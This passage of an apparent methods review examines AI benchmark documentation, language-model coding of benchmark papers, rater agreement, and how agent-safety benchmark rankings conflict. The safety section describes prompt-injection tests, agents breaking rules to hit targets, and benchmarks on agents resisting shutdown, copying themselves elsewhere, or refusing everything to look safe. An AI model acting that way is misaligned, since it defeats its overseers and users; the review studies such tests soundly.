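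The comparison of results has a similar weakness. In 181 cases, several organisations had reported a score for the same model on the same measure, and in 94 of those (52%) the scores differed by more than the threshold. Some of these differences must be real, since evaluators use different settings. But the team found that its software matched names to the right benchmarks only 77.4% of the time, so some of the scores may come from different tests.

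### What makers know and what outsiders can check

Benchmark developers can easily fill in a documentation sheet in detail because they know whether they paid experts to check the answers, how many questions they discarded, and who has seen the private test set. But they also want people to use their benchmark, so they have little reason to disclose weaknesses, such as a third of the answers having been written in a hurry by one student.

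Outside reviewers have less at stake than a benchmark's makers but usually see only what the makers publish. If they find no sign of a quality check, they can't tell whether the makers skipped it or just didn't mention it. McGregor and colleagues warn that their own scores are probably too low for this reason. Outside scores therefore partly measure disclosure, which would favour a mediocre benchmark with thorough documentation over a better one that discloses less.

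McGregor and colleagues plan to let makers score their own benchmarks without requiring evidence, and expect those scores to replace the ones from outsiders. They argue that makers have details nobody else has, and that a paper by the makers is no stronger as evidence than a direct statement from them. But outsiders can check parts of a paper, for example by running its code, while they can't easily check a statement that the makers have never shown the questions to a paying partner. If self-scores become the norm, checklists will lose their main advantage over documentation sheets.

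As a compromise, makers could fill in the sheet and link each answer to evidence, and an outsider could check a random sample of the answers. Reuel and colleagues already ask makers who use the BetterBench checklist to justify every answer. The sample has to be fairly large for this to work. If 3 of 27 answers are wrong, checking 5 at random has a 47% chance of finding at least one error, and checking 10 has a 77% chance. Outsiders may also be unable to see the evidence for the answers that matter most, such as those about private data.

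### Evidence of use

There is little evidence that benchmark makers use these tools. Most of what is known comes from the papers that introduced them, which were published too early to measure uptake. Bordes and colleagues encourage others to create factsheets, but they filled in the three published examples themselves. Makers must submit a completed checklist to be listed on the BetterBench website, and Reuel and colleagues suggest that regulators could require a minimum score. That would create demand, but they also warn that the assessment cannot show whether a benchmark suits a particular use.

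The clearest users of BetterBench are designers of other schemes. McGregor and colleagues drew five failure modes and nineteen mitigations from it, and Evaluation Cards used it as one of the models for its own framework. But Anka Reuel co-wrote all three papers, so this is only weak evidence of outside interest.

Figures from *Evaluation Cards* suggest that voluntary documentation is hard to obtain. The Evaluation Cards site has one field reserved for makers to report whether a benchmark is still in use, and it was empty for all 635 benchmarks. The field for a preregistration, a public plan filed before the work begins, was also empty for all of them. The site was new, so makers may not have known about the first field, but Reuel and colleagues also point out that forms requiring manual entry have not been widely adopted. The twelve people they interviewed were generally positive about the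 site, although they were recruited through the researchers' own contacts. Integration with Hugging Face was under way in June 2026.

The practices that the checklists recommend are also far from universal. *BenchMarker* (2026) examined 39 papers that introduced multiple-choice benchmarks between 2013 and 2025, and found that 23% reported no quality control and 49% did not compare their dataset's quality with that of others. Some benchmark makers assumed that questions taken from human examinations were sound, but *BenchMarker* found flaws in those too. Many of the papers may predate the checklists, so the figures can't show whether checklists help.

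More specialised checklists may be easier to follow. *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (2025) has items that apply directly to programming tests, such as whether each problem has a reference solution and whether sensitive information has been removed from the data. But a separate checklist for every subject would bring back the problem of incompatible schemes.

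Evaluation Cards aims to replace forms with programs that extract the information. This saves benchmark makers work, but the program that generates the benchmark cards checks only whether each statement is accurate, not whether the card omits something more important. A card could correctly list a benchmark's licence, languages and number of questions but omit its makers' admission that many of the answers are wrong.

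## Classification by language models

Bean and colleagues needed 29 specialists to classify 445 benchmark papers. A language model can apply one set of definitions to a thousand papers, and researchers who later improve a definition can rerun the whole classification. The main risk is that the model misapplies a definition in the same way every time, and classifying more papers does not correct this error.

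### Definitions, quotations and automatic checks

In November 2026, Barres and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to classify benchmarks on their six dimensions of organisational work. They gave the model the definitions and each benchmark's full paper, or a web page or similar document for the 39 benchmarks where they found no paper. They did not provide code or task files, because many benchmark makers don't release them.

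The definitions come with notes on borderline cases. "Information structure" concerns who holds the knowledge that a task requires. For example, a task qualifies if the agent has to ask an accountant for a figure, but not if it has to search 200 files supplied with the task, because it can reach all of them by itself. A client's deadline counts as a time constraint, but a limit on the test's computing time does not.

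For each dimension, the model answers separate yes-or-no questions about whether the paper mentions it, claims it and measures it. A mention can be anywhere in the paper, even in its list of limitations. A claim must concern the benchmark's own tasks, environment or grading. A measurement can be a separate score or an analysis of failures.

For every "yes", the model must supply a word-for-word quotation of at most forty words. A program then searches the paper for the quotation and deletes the label if it isn't there.

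Checking that quotations appear in the papers is useful because models sometimes invent them. When Caban asked three models to support their classifications of 55 papers with quotations, 8–10% of the quotations did not appear in the papers. Caban kept the labels because a label can be right even if its quotation is false. Barres and colleagues deleted such labels, so they probably lost some correct ones. The check also doesn't detect dimensions that the model overlooked, because a "no" needs no quotation, and it doesn't show whether a genuine quotation supports the label.

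The researchers developed the definitions by running the model, comparing its labels with what they had meant, and rewriting the notes where the two differed. They therefore used some instruments both to improve the definitions and to produce the results, as in the 2022 rating study.

### What 522 papers mention, claim and measure

Barres and colleagues collected 522 prominent benchmarks from three sources: 106 from two public indices, 321 from conference papers of 2023 to 2026 that had received an award or a prominent presentation slot, and 166 that at least two of five leading AI developers had reported when releasing models. The three counts add up to more than 522 because some benchmarks appeared in more than one group.

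To find the conference papers, the researchers had a model read the titles and abstracts of about 66,000 papers and pick out 6,181 that mainly introduced a benchmark. Unlike the keyword searches used in most literature reviews, this method can find a benchmark even if its makers don't call it one. But it adds another classification by a model, and the researchers don't report testing its accuracy.

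| Dimension | What it concerns | Benchmarks that claim it |
|---|---|---|
| Task interdependence | Whether the work depends on other people's activities | 19 (4%) |
| Information structure | Who holds the necessary knowledge | 66 (13%) |
| Authority structure | Who may decide or approve | 27 (5%) |
| Temporal structure | When and in what order things must happen | 34 (7%) |
| Incentive structure | Whether interests conflict and actions have consequences | 44 (8%) |
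| Environmental dynamism | Whether conditions change during the work | 45 (9%) |
| At least one | | 118 (23%) |

Of the papers, 312 (60%) mention at least one dimension and 81 (16%) measure at least one. A single yes-or-no question could therefore have produced any figure from 16% to 60%, depending on how the researchers worded it. The choice of sample made little difference, since the share of papers with a claim was 22% or 23% in each of the three groups.

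The 23% probably overstates how many benchmarks represent work in an organisation. An adversary or attacker was the most common reason for a claim on incentives (12 of 44), and a world or system that changes by itself was the most common reason for a claim on dynamism (27 of 45). Vending-Bench 2, in which an AI runs a vending business, counts towards three dimensions although it has no colleagues, managers or approvals. Colleagues hold the necessary knowledge in only 4 of the 66 benchmarks that claim information structure.

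In a second pass, the model examined the 235 claimed dimensions more closely. According to the papers, the tasks require the relevant kind of coordination in 55% of cases. In 36%, the environment provides a means of achieving it, such as approval rules or a chat channel, and in 37%, the grading checks the outcome.

Here the model could answer "yes", "absent" (the paper rules the feature out) or "not established" (the paper doesn't settle it), which avoids the ambiguity of "N/A" in the 2022 rubric. The distinction between the last two answers mattered a good deal for the means of coordination, where the model answered "yes" in 84 cases, "absent" in 8 and "not established" in 143. Barres and colleagues treat all the second-pass results as exploratory, since a benchmark may contain an approval step that its paper doesn't describe.

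### From 1 in 49 to 42 in 129

Organisational content has become more common. Of the 49 benchmarks published before 2023, 1 (2%) claims any of the six dimensions, compared with 42 of the 129 (33%) published between January and October 2026. The published totals imply a share of about 19–23% for the years in between.

The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but older and newer benchmarks entered the sample in different ways. The conference papers start in 2023, so an older benchmark could enter the sample only if an index still listed it or developers had reported it since 2023. Barres and colleagues also point out that recent versions of the indices favour tests of agents. The trend is therefore clear for the benchmarks that people now follow, but less clear for all the benchmarks published each year.

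### A comparison sample chosen for its organisational content

The researchers also classified 523 conference papers whose titles and abstracts suggested they were organisational or used games. They included games because players, like employees, often have their own information and interests.

| | Prominent (522) | Organisational or game-based (523) |
|---|---|---|
| Mention at least one dimension | 60% | 93% |
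| Claim at least one | 23% | 77% |
| Measure at least one | 16% | 57% |
| Claim authority structure | 5% | 16% |

Barres and colleagues conclude that benchmarks with organisational content exist but are rarely among the most prominent. The comparison is also a weak test of the method. It shows that the model can find the dimensions when they are common, but a high share of claims was to be expected, because the model that selected the papers searched for "other actors whose roles, decisions, information or interests matter", which is close to a summary of several dimensions.

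Some disagreements between the two steps are worth a closer look. Of the 294 papers selected as organisational but not game-based, there were 53 in which the model found no claimed dimension after reading the full text. Some of these papers may use the office only as a setting, while in others the model may have missed a claimed dimension.

Even in this sample, only 19 of the 272 benchmarks that claim information structure include situations where colleagues or other members of an organisation hold the necessary knowledge.

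### How the model coded TheAgentCompany

TheAgentCompany is a benchmark in which an AI agent works as an employee of a simulated software company. It is one of the clearest cases of organisational content in the main sample, and one of only two benchmarks there whose tasks depend on the work of colleagues. The model gave it these levels:

| Dimension | Highest level |
|---|---|
| Task interdependence | Claim |
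| Information structure | Measure |
| Authority structure | Mention |
| Temporal structure | Mention |
| Incentive structure | Claim |
| Environmental dynamism | Mention |

The evidence for "measure" is a sentence about RocketChat, the program through which the agent talks to its simulated colleagues. The benchmark's makers found low scores on tasks that use it and suggested that models lack communication skills. The label is defensible because, under the rules, a failure analysis that attributes errors to the dimension is sufficient. But tasks that involve chat may also be harder for other reasons, and poor communication isn't quite the same as difficulty in finding out who knows what. The label therefore rests on the makers' interpretation of a result, which is weaker evidence than showing that the benchmark isolates the dimension.

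The claim on incentives is based on a task in which a colleague has requested more items than the budget allows, and the agent negotiates a smaller order. Under the definition, interests conflict only if the other person wants a different outcome. They would conflict if the colleague were determined to get everything on the list, but not if the colleague had misread the budget and immediately agreed to cut the order. The published quotation fits both cases, so a second rater would have to read more of the paper.

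The low level for authority is surprising for a simulated company, where an employee would probably need permission for some things. The model may have missed a relevant passage, the tasks may contain approvals that the paper doesn't describe, or the tasks may give the agent all the authority it needs. Finding out would require reading the task files.

### What the researchers did and did not validate

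The researchers read some of the model's output while revising the definitions, but the appendices describe no comparison between its labels and those of people who classified the same papers independently. The researchers also report no estimate of how often the model was wrong.

They repeated the classification of 40 benchmarks with identical settings, and the two runs agreed on 94% of the claim labels. Much of this agreement could be due to chance, because claims are rare. In the main sample, the model answered "yes" to 235 of 3,132 questions about claims (7.5%), and two runs that answered "yes" at random at that rate would agree 86% of the time. If the 40 benchmarks were typical of the main sample, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was about 0.57. Each run would then have found about 18 claims, with only 11 in common. If the 40 came equally from both samples, claims would have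 been more common and kappa about 0.82.

Small error rates also matter more when the model answers six questions about each benchmark and a single "yes" is enough for the benchmark to be counted. If the model wrongly answers "yes" to 2% of the questions whose right answer is "no", about 11% of benchmarks with no organisational content would appear to claim at least one dimension (1 − 0.98⁶ ≈ 0.11).

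The main finding could hold even if the model made many errors. For half of the prominent benchmarks to have organisational content, the model would need to have missed it in 143 (35%) of the 404 where it found none. The smaller figures are more sensitive to errors. If the model made ten mistakes in the same direction on authority, the true number of benchmarks could be 17 or 37 instead of 27.

Two of the paper's four authors, Victor Barres and Aden Barton, work at Mercor, which supplies AI developers with training data and evaluations made by experts. Mercor could benefit if developers wanted more benchmarks of the kind the paper recommends. Barres also led the work on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark that the paper uses as an example and rates favorably, with separate measurements on two dimensions. One is interdependence, which τ²-bench measures by comparing agents that act alone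 with agents that must guide a simulated user. Success fell by 18% for GPT-4.1 and 25% for o4-mini when they had to guide the user. The authors disclose Barres's connection and say that the same automated procedure coded every benchmark. This rules out special treatment by hand, although the people who wrote the definitions already knew τ²-bench well.

### Using a model to invent the categories

In *DREAM*, Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the evaluation of "deep research" agents, which search the web and write long reports. They had a model derive categories from existing benchmarks, whereas Barres and colleagues took their categories from organisation theory and had a model apply them.

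Several agents running on Claude Opus 4.5 first went through the documentation, grading instructions and source code of four benchmarks and extracted 48 criteria, each with a short description. A single model then sorted the criteria by meaning. The result was four broad categories:

- **Presentation quality:** the report is clear and well organised.
- **Task compliance:** it answers the question and follows the instructions.
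- **Analytical depth:** it reasons well and draws the material together.
- **Source quality:** credible sources support its statements.

This saves a lot of reading, and the categories are plausible. The researchers required every category to contain criteria from more than one benchmark, to prevent categories that merely reproduced one benchmark's structure. The rule does that, but it also means that a concern found in only one benchmark can't have its own category. For instance, if only one of the four had tested whether a report was up to date, the model would have had to put that criterion under a broader heading.

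The researchers checked the categories by converting each criterion into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and plotting the results with UMAP. Criteria in the same category tended to appear close together. This is only weak support for the categories, because the model had sorted the same descriptions by similarity of meaning, which would tend to produce this pattern. The paper's main text describes the conversion as a step before the sorting, while the appendix describes it as a later check. If the main text is right, the plot partly shows the information that produced the categories.

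A better test would be to have several people sort the 48 criteria and see whether their groups are similar. Researchers could compare two sortings by counting how many of the 1,128 possible pairs of criteria both people put together or both kept apart. They would again need to correct for chance, because two random sortings into four equal groups would agree on about 64% of pairs.

The four categories don't reveal any gaps by themselves, because all five existing benchmarks that Ben Avraham and colleagues map onto them have at least one measure in every category. Their main criticism is that benchmarks check whether a report's citations support its statements but seldom check whether the statements are true. To make this criticism, the researchers had to draw a distinction within "source quality" by argument, since a pipeline that only sorts existing criteria can't identify criteria that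 nobody has written.

### What 55 papers report about their raters

Research on evaluating AI agents often lacks evidence about raters. Caban's August 2026 scan sorted 55 papers by how they reported agreement.

| What the paper reports | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement statistic | 26 | 47% |
| Only a raw percentage | 5 | 9% |
| A chance-corrected coefficient that doesn't suit the study's design | 11 | 20% |
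| A suitable coefficient without a stated threshold or reason | 2 | 4% |
| A suitable coefficient with both | 11 | 20% |

Thirty-one papers (56%) have no chance-corrected statistic. Caban describes only the 26 in the top row this way, but the five that give only a raw percentage don't have one either.

By Caban's count, 44 of these hand-picked papers (80%) fall short in some way. Five of those had no ratings to report on, and excluding them leaves 39 of 50 (78%). Whether a coefficient suits a design is partly a matter of opinion, and the share that falls short ranges from 61% to 84% across the study's four raters (Caban and three language models).

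A typical mismatch is to use a coefficient that treats every disagreement as equally serious when the scores are on a five-point scale. Another mistake, especially easy to make with language models, is to treat several runs of one model as separate raters, as four of the eleven papers in the third row did.

### Why repeated runs are not separate raters

Repeated runs of one model show whether its answers are consistent, but they don't provide independent classifications, because they share the same training and the same systematic errors. The runs differ only because the software chooses each word partly at random, to a degree the user can set.

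Suppose a model classifies 100 papers. It always gets 75 right, always gets 20 wrong because it misreads a definition, and guesses on the other 5 with even odds of being right. Two runs will agree on about 97 or 98 papers, but each will be right on about 77 or 78. A majority vote over a hundred runs would make the answers for those 5 more consistent, but it wouldn't correct the 20 errors caused by the misread definition.

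A language model can score answers consistently but inaccurately. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) tested two small models by having each score every answer three times. LLaMA-3-8B gave identical scores 97.3% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 92.3%, but LLaMA's scores matched human ratings less well. On mathematics, their correlation with human ratings was 0.026, compared with 0.506 for Qwen's.

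*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found that nine of twelve models needed only one run to reach a reliability of 0.80, and the other three needed two. However, each model was systematically too strict or too lenient in its own way, so more runs would have made its scores more precise without correcting this error. Much of the variation between runs came from the randomness setting, so researchers can make a model look more reliable by turning the setting down.

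Repeated runs are still useful for finding questions that a model can't answer consistently. In *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025), the most consistent of three models gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of cases on MT-Bench, the test of conversation. Consistency this low is a good reason to distrust the labels. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026), a model answered 44 questions about one paper eight times. Its answers were very similar for factual questions, such as the publication reference (0.92 on a scale where 1 means identical), but the average similarity over all questions was 0.66.

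A model can rate papers consistently without always following the rubric, as one of Caban's three models did. Under the instructions, a paper without any agreement statistic also had to receive the code for a missing statistic. Qwen3 broke this rule in 36 of the 127 cases where it applied, while the other two models never did. Yet over five runs, Qwen3 was 98% consistent about which statistic, if any, a paper reported.

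Using several different models helps catch errors, but not the errors they share. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) compared how models and human coders classified instructions for coding agents. Agreement (kappa) was 0.67–0.80 between models but only 0.46–0.52 between models and people. Looking only at agreement between models would have made the categories seem much clearer than they were.

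Using several models together doesn't necessarily give better labels either. In a study that Caban cites, researchers had people and models judge the output of AI agents. A panel of three models agreed with people at a kappa of 0.43, while a single model, GPT-4o-mini, reached 0.57. Two people agreed with each other at 0.84.

### Why raters should not see existing labels

Checking a label is quicker than classifying a paper from scratch, so researchers often show a rater the existing label and ask whether it is right, as the Evaluation Cards team did with its automatic categories. The resulting agreement is weak evidence of how clear the categories are.

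Suppose two raters independently give each paper one of two equally common labels, and they agree on 70% of papers. Kappa is then 0.40. If the second rater can see the first one's labels and copies half of them, agreement rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 85%, and kappa to 0.70. That is above Krippendorff's minimum for tentative conclusions, although neither the rubric nor the raters' understanding of it has improved.

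Seeing human annotations can also influence how language models classify. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) had models judge whether AI agents handled private information appropriately. Agreement rose between every pair of models when the researchers showed them human annotations. Some of the increase may be legitimate, because examples can clarify what the researchers want, but agreement alone can't show whether the models learned a standard or copied answers.

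Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, isolated the effect of labels by keeping the texts the same. Models compared a summary by a language model with one by older software. The summaries had no labels, correct labels, swapped labels or an official-looking badge that carried no information. The labels and badges affected both the models' choices and the reasons they gave. The effect was much smaller when a model had to write down its evidence first and then score the summaries from those notes, which it could not change.

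Visible labels can also make judgements worse. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment*, Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026) had three models judge decisions about whether entries in two databases referred to the same thing. One pair of entries that did not match was for the 2001 film *The Fast and the Furious* and for the whole series. When the models saw a program's decision as a label and scored it, the probability that a correct decision scored higher than an incorrect one ranged from 0.12 to 0.87, depending on the model, data and prompt, compared with 0.5 for guessing. When the models decided for themselves without the label, the comparable figure was 0.93–0.95 on medical terms.

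Reversing the visible decision changed the score by more than 2 points out of 10 in 53–99% of pairs. Such a change is not necessarily a fault, because a good judge should change its score when a right answer becomes a wrong one. The comparison with and without labels is better evidence, although the tasks were not identical and most of the non-matching pairs were random, which made them easy to recognise.

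Barres and colleagues chose well by this standard when they gave their model only the documents and the definitions. They also required it to record where in the benchmark the dimension appeared, and in what form, before determining whether a claim counted.

### Comparing a model with people

Some researchers who use models as raters test them against people. *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026), a study of software-engineering research, fixed its codebook before a model applied it, then compared the model's answers with those of two human coders on 88 papers. For the problem a paper addressed, raw agreement was 67–82% and kappa was 0.64–0.80. For the paper's "posture", raw agreement was higher, at 83–86%, but kappa was mostly lower, at 0.59–0.68, so percentages alone would have made posture look easier to classify.

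*Between the Commits* (2026) used both models and people to classify instructions, in stages. Two models from competing companies classified 100 instructions, and a researcher used their disagreements to clarify the codebook. As a test, a person then classified 55 instructions independently and agreed with each model at a kappa of about 0.71.

A similar test for the 522 benchmarks would need a carefully chosen sample. A random sample of 50 would include only two or three that claim authority structure, too few to tell whether the model detects it. A better test would draw separate samples from the benchmarks with and without claims, and hide the model's labels from the readers. If people read 60 of the 404 benchmarks without claims and found none that the model had missed, the model would probably have missed no more than about 20 of the 404. Adding 20 would raise the share with organisational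 content from 23% to 26%.

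## Whether differences in classification predict differences in scores

Classifying a benchmark accurately may do little to help predict its scores. If a simulated test and a realistic one rank the same models in the same order, someone choosing a model can use either. Researchers have looked for a connection between labels and scores by comparing rankings from benchmarks with different labels, grouping benchmarks whose scores rise and fall together, and rating the demands of individual questions.

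### Six axes for 40 agent-safety benchmarks

Li and colleagues designed their six axes partly to explain why safety benchmarks lead to different conclusions about the same models. Two of the axes, environment fidelity and the capability envelope, are their versions of realism and autonomy, and the other four are specific to safety testing.

| Axis | What the rater decides | Values and number of benchmarks |
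|---|---|---|
| Adversarial pressure | Where the pressure to misbehave comes from | environment, such as a malicious web page (13); other agents (9); incentives in the task (8); the agent's own tendencies (6); the user (4) |
| Environment fidelity | How realistic the setting is | sandboxed (34); real tools in containers (4); tool responses invented by a language model (1); live systems (1) |
| Capability envelope | What the agent may do | fixed tools (26); open tools (7); planning with memory (6); text only (1) |
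| Scoring method | Who or what decides that behaviour was unsafe | fixed rules (28); a language model (7); a combination (4); human-written rubrics (1) |
| Granularity | What counts as unsafe | a single forbidden action (16); a pattern over many scenarios (11); the outcome of a whole task (10); an underlying disposition (3) |
| Safety and usefulness | Whether the test also covers useful work | safety only (24); separate scores (12); one combined score (3); unnecessary refusals (1) |

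A model that refuses everything could look perfectly safe on the 24 benchmarks that measure only safety. The six benchmarks on an agent's own tendencies cover behaviour such as resisting shutdown or copying itself to other computers, and all date from 2025 or 2026.

In this sample, many values occur only in fixed combinations. For instance, all six benchmarks that allow planning with memory also test attacks through the environment, run in a sandbox, use fixed scoring rules and check for single actions. All nine multi-agent benchmarks are sandboxed and allow only fixed tools. A reader can't use these 40 benchmarks to isolate the effect of planning or multi-agent work on the results, because too many other features change along with each.

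The labels for risk coverage had only a weak check. The first author read the papers and recorded how far each of 45 entries (the 40 benchmarks and five related datasets and tools) covered each of ten risks. Three language models then checked the completed table for errors and suggested no change to 99.1% of the 450 labels. Li and colleagues warn that this figure does not show independent agreement and probably overstates reliability, because the models could see the existing labels.

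The figure also implies that only four labels drew a suggested change, and the paper reports that at least two of the three models objected to each of four labels. If both are right, no label had just one objector, which would be surprising if the models had worked separately. The check covered only the risks, and the paper reports no similar check of the six axes.

### Twelve models on four benchmarks

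Li and colleagues compared twelve models on four benchmarks to see whether the choice of benchmark matters. In AgentHarm, a user asks an agent to carry out harmful tasks. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. In ODCV-Bench, an agent can meet a performance target by breaking ethical or legal rules.

The researchers ran 50 cases per model on AgentHarm and on InjecAgent, and up to 250 on AgentDojo. They took the ODCV-Bench results from that benchmark's published scores. (Two of them, Miles Li and Benjamin Fung, had helped to create it.) They then ranked the models by how often each behaved unsafely. These are the results for half of the models:

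| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4% | 50% | 0% | 36% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | missing | 92% | 42% | 16% |

Grok 4.20 was the least safe of all the models on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo.

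### Kendall's W

The researchers measured overall agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1:

W = 12*S* / (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*))

Here *m* is the number of rankings and *n* the number of models. To find *S*, add up the ranks of each model, subtract the average total from each model's total, square the differences and add the squares. Suppose three benchmarks rank four models:

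| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Model B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Model C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Model D | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

The average total is 7.5, so *S* is 12.25 + 2.25 + 0.25 + 20.25 = 35. W is then (12 × 35) / (9 × 60), or about 0.78. W would be 1 if the rankings were identical, which would spread the totals as far apart as possible, and 0 if every model had the same total.

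For the four safety benchmarks, Li and colleagues report a W of 0.10 with a *p*-value of 0.94, so random rankings would show at least this much agreement 94% of the time. Four random rankings have an average W of 0.25 rather than 0, because some models get low totals by luck. The reported W is therefore lower than expected from chance, and it corresponds to an average correlation of −0.2 between pairs of rankings.

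W can also be low when some of the benchmarks agree. If two of them ranked the models in one order and the other two in exactly the reverse order, W would be 0. The researchers therefore also compared the benchmarks in pairs. The strongest correlation was negative, between AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench (−0.53 on a scale from −1 to 1), but it was not statistically significant after they corrected for the six comparisons.

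### How firm is the result?

The overall test covers only eleven models, because Llama 4 Maverick had no AgentHarm result. Ten of them tied at 0% on InjecAgent, and Grok's 2% is a single case out of 50, so the InjecAgent ranking, one of four, contains almost no information. On AgentHarm, one case separates 4% from 6%. The test could also easily miss modest agreement, since W would have to reach about 0.46 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

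The published scores, which are rounded, give a W of 0.15, or 0.19 with the standard correction for ties, instead of 0.10. The way the researchers handled ties may explain the difference. None of these values is close to significance.

In the AgentDojo scores, every attack succeeded against three leading models, although none succeeded against them in InjecAgent. Li and colleagues attribute this to capable models following all instructions, including hidden ones, and note that four of AgentDojo's five settings ranked the models similarly, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.92. But a systematic scoring error would affect all the settings in the same way, so this agreement doesn't rule one out. They calculated the unsafe rate as one minus AgentDojo's "security" value, which is correct if that value counts failed attacks but reverses the ranking if it counts successful ones.

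The paper contains no direct evidence of a mistake. Still, if the AgentDojo scale were reversed, W would be about 0.56 after correcting for ties (*p* ≈ 0.01). The conclusion that the rankings are unrelated therefore depends on this one score, and it would be worth checking a few of the original transcripts.

### Which difference matters?

Even if the rankings conflict, these four benchmarks can't show which axis is responsible. The most similar pair, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, differs on two axes. AgentHarm and InjecAgent differ on three, and every other pair differs on at least four. The benchmarks also cover three different risks, so a model's rank could change because of the risk being tested rather than the method.

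The most useful comparison is between AgentDojo and InjecAgent, the most similar pair. They have the same source of pressure, type of tool access, scoring method and granularity, but differ in environment fidelity and in whether they report usefulness. Reporting usefulness can't affect whether an attack succeeds, so if the scores are right, the gap between 100% and 0% must come from the environment or from something the axes don't cover, such as the wording of the attacks. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their taxonomy does not predict how much two benchmarks will disagree.

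A better experiment would change one axis at a time. For example, researchers could run the same 100 attacks on the same models with simulated tools and then with real ones. They could also score one set of transcripts twice, once with fixed rules and once with a language model, without running the agents again.

### Do realistic tests find more unsafe behaviour?

Li and colleagues make a stronger claim about fidelity, that rates of unsafe behaviour are consistently higher on more realistic benchmarks than on less realistic ones that test similar risks. Their main example is OpenAgentSafety, in which agents with real tools in containers behaved unsafely in 50–86% of cases. In ToolEmu, where a language model simulates the tools' responses, the figure was 23.9%.

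These numbers are hard to compare. The 23.9% is for the safest agent in the ToolEmu study, while 50–86% is a range that covers only tasks OpenAgentSafety classes as "safety-vulnerable". The studies also used different tasks. Other results in the same survey fit the claim poorly. Attacks in PoisonedRAG, a sandboxed benchmark, succeeded 91–99% of the time, while the rates on ODCV-Bench, which uses containers, ranged from 12% to 67%. But those benchmarks test different risks, so they don't refute the claim either.

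The comparison of AgentDojo and InjecAgent supports the idea that differences in classification predict differences in scores. All twelve models did worse on AgentDojo, which the survey classifies as the more realistic of the two. However, the doubt about the scoring matters most for this comparison. The classification is also uncertain, since one table in the survey lists AgentDojo under containers and another lists it as a "tool-use sim".

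Realism could also make agents look safer. In WASP, which uses live websites, up to 86% of attacks partly succeeded, but the agents often lacked the capability to complete what the attacker wanted. WASP calls this "security by incompetence". The same agent might finish the harmful task in a simple simulation with three clearly labelled tools. An evaluator would need to measure ordinary task completion in both settings to distinguish an agent that resists an attack from one that tries but fails to complete it.

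### Grouping benchmarks by models' scores

One can avoid hand-made labels and group benchmarks by the scores themselves. If models that do well on one test also do well on another, the two may depend on the same abilities. Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden variables, called factors, that would account for these correlations. With a single factor, the score of model *j* on benchmark *i* is

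*z*ᵢⱼ = λᵢ*g*ⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ

where *z* is the score on a standard scale, *g* is the model's position on the factor and *e* is everything specific to that benchmark. The loading λ shows how closely the benchmark follows the factor. If two benchmarks have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, their scores should have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

Early studies found different factor structures in model scores. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which it named reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found one strong general factor, accounting for 65.6% of the variance across twelve tests, and a weaker one for knowledge, reading and writing. *Observational Scaling Laws and the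 Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used a related method on 77 models and described a general component, one for mathematics and coding, and one mainly for programming.

More recent data favour a single factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor.

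The conflicting results may reflect the choice of tests and models. The *ADELE technical blog* points out that psychologists needed decades to assemble tests that covered most aspects of human intelligence, and that AI may require a different range of tests. It is also hard to know what a factor represents. Researchers name a factor by looking at which tests load on it, so its interpretation still depends on their judgement. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that the "comprehension" factor found by Burnell and colleagues had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's size, so the factor may partly reflect model size.

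### Do benchmarks with the same label have similar scores?

In the most direct comparison of labels and scores, Epoch AI sorted benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", then calculated how similarly each pair ranked the models. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones, so the labels predict only a little about how similar two benchmarks' rankings will be. The difference might be larger without the "other" category, whose benchmarks have no particular reason to resemble one another. The data are also thin, because two benchmarks needed only five models in common to be included. With five models, a correlation between two rankings is significant by the usual test only if the rankings match perfectly.

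Models have also improved on almost everything over time, which creates correlations between unrelated tests. Suppose that on two benchmarks, four new models take ranks 1 to 4 and four old models take ranks 5 to 8, but the second benchmark reverses the first's order within each group. The rank correlation over all eight models is still 0.52, although it is −1 among the four new models a buyer would consider.

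Epoch AI warns about this effect because some of its benchmarks have results for models from 2019 to 2025. It also affects other studies with a long time span, such as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), which found strong positive correlations between 14 benchmarks across 39 models from the same period. Li and colleagues compared models available at about the same time, which may be one reason they found so little agreement. They also measured unsafe behaviour, while Epoch AI's benchmarks mainly measure capability.

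### "Claudiness"

Epoch AI uses the correlations to combine 41 benchmarks into a single capability index. In its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for about half of the variance. The second is only borderline statistically significant. Models score high on it if, relative to their general level, they do well at computer work and poorly on vision and the hardest mathematics. The benchmark with the largest weight is TheAgentCompany, the simulated software company described earlier.

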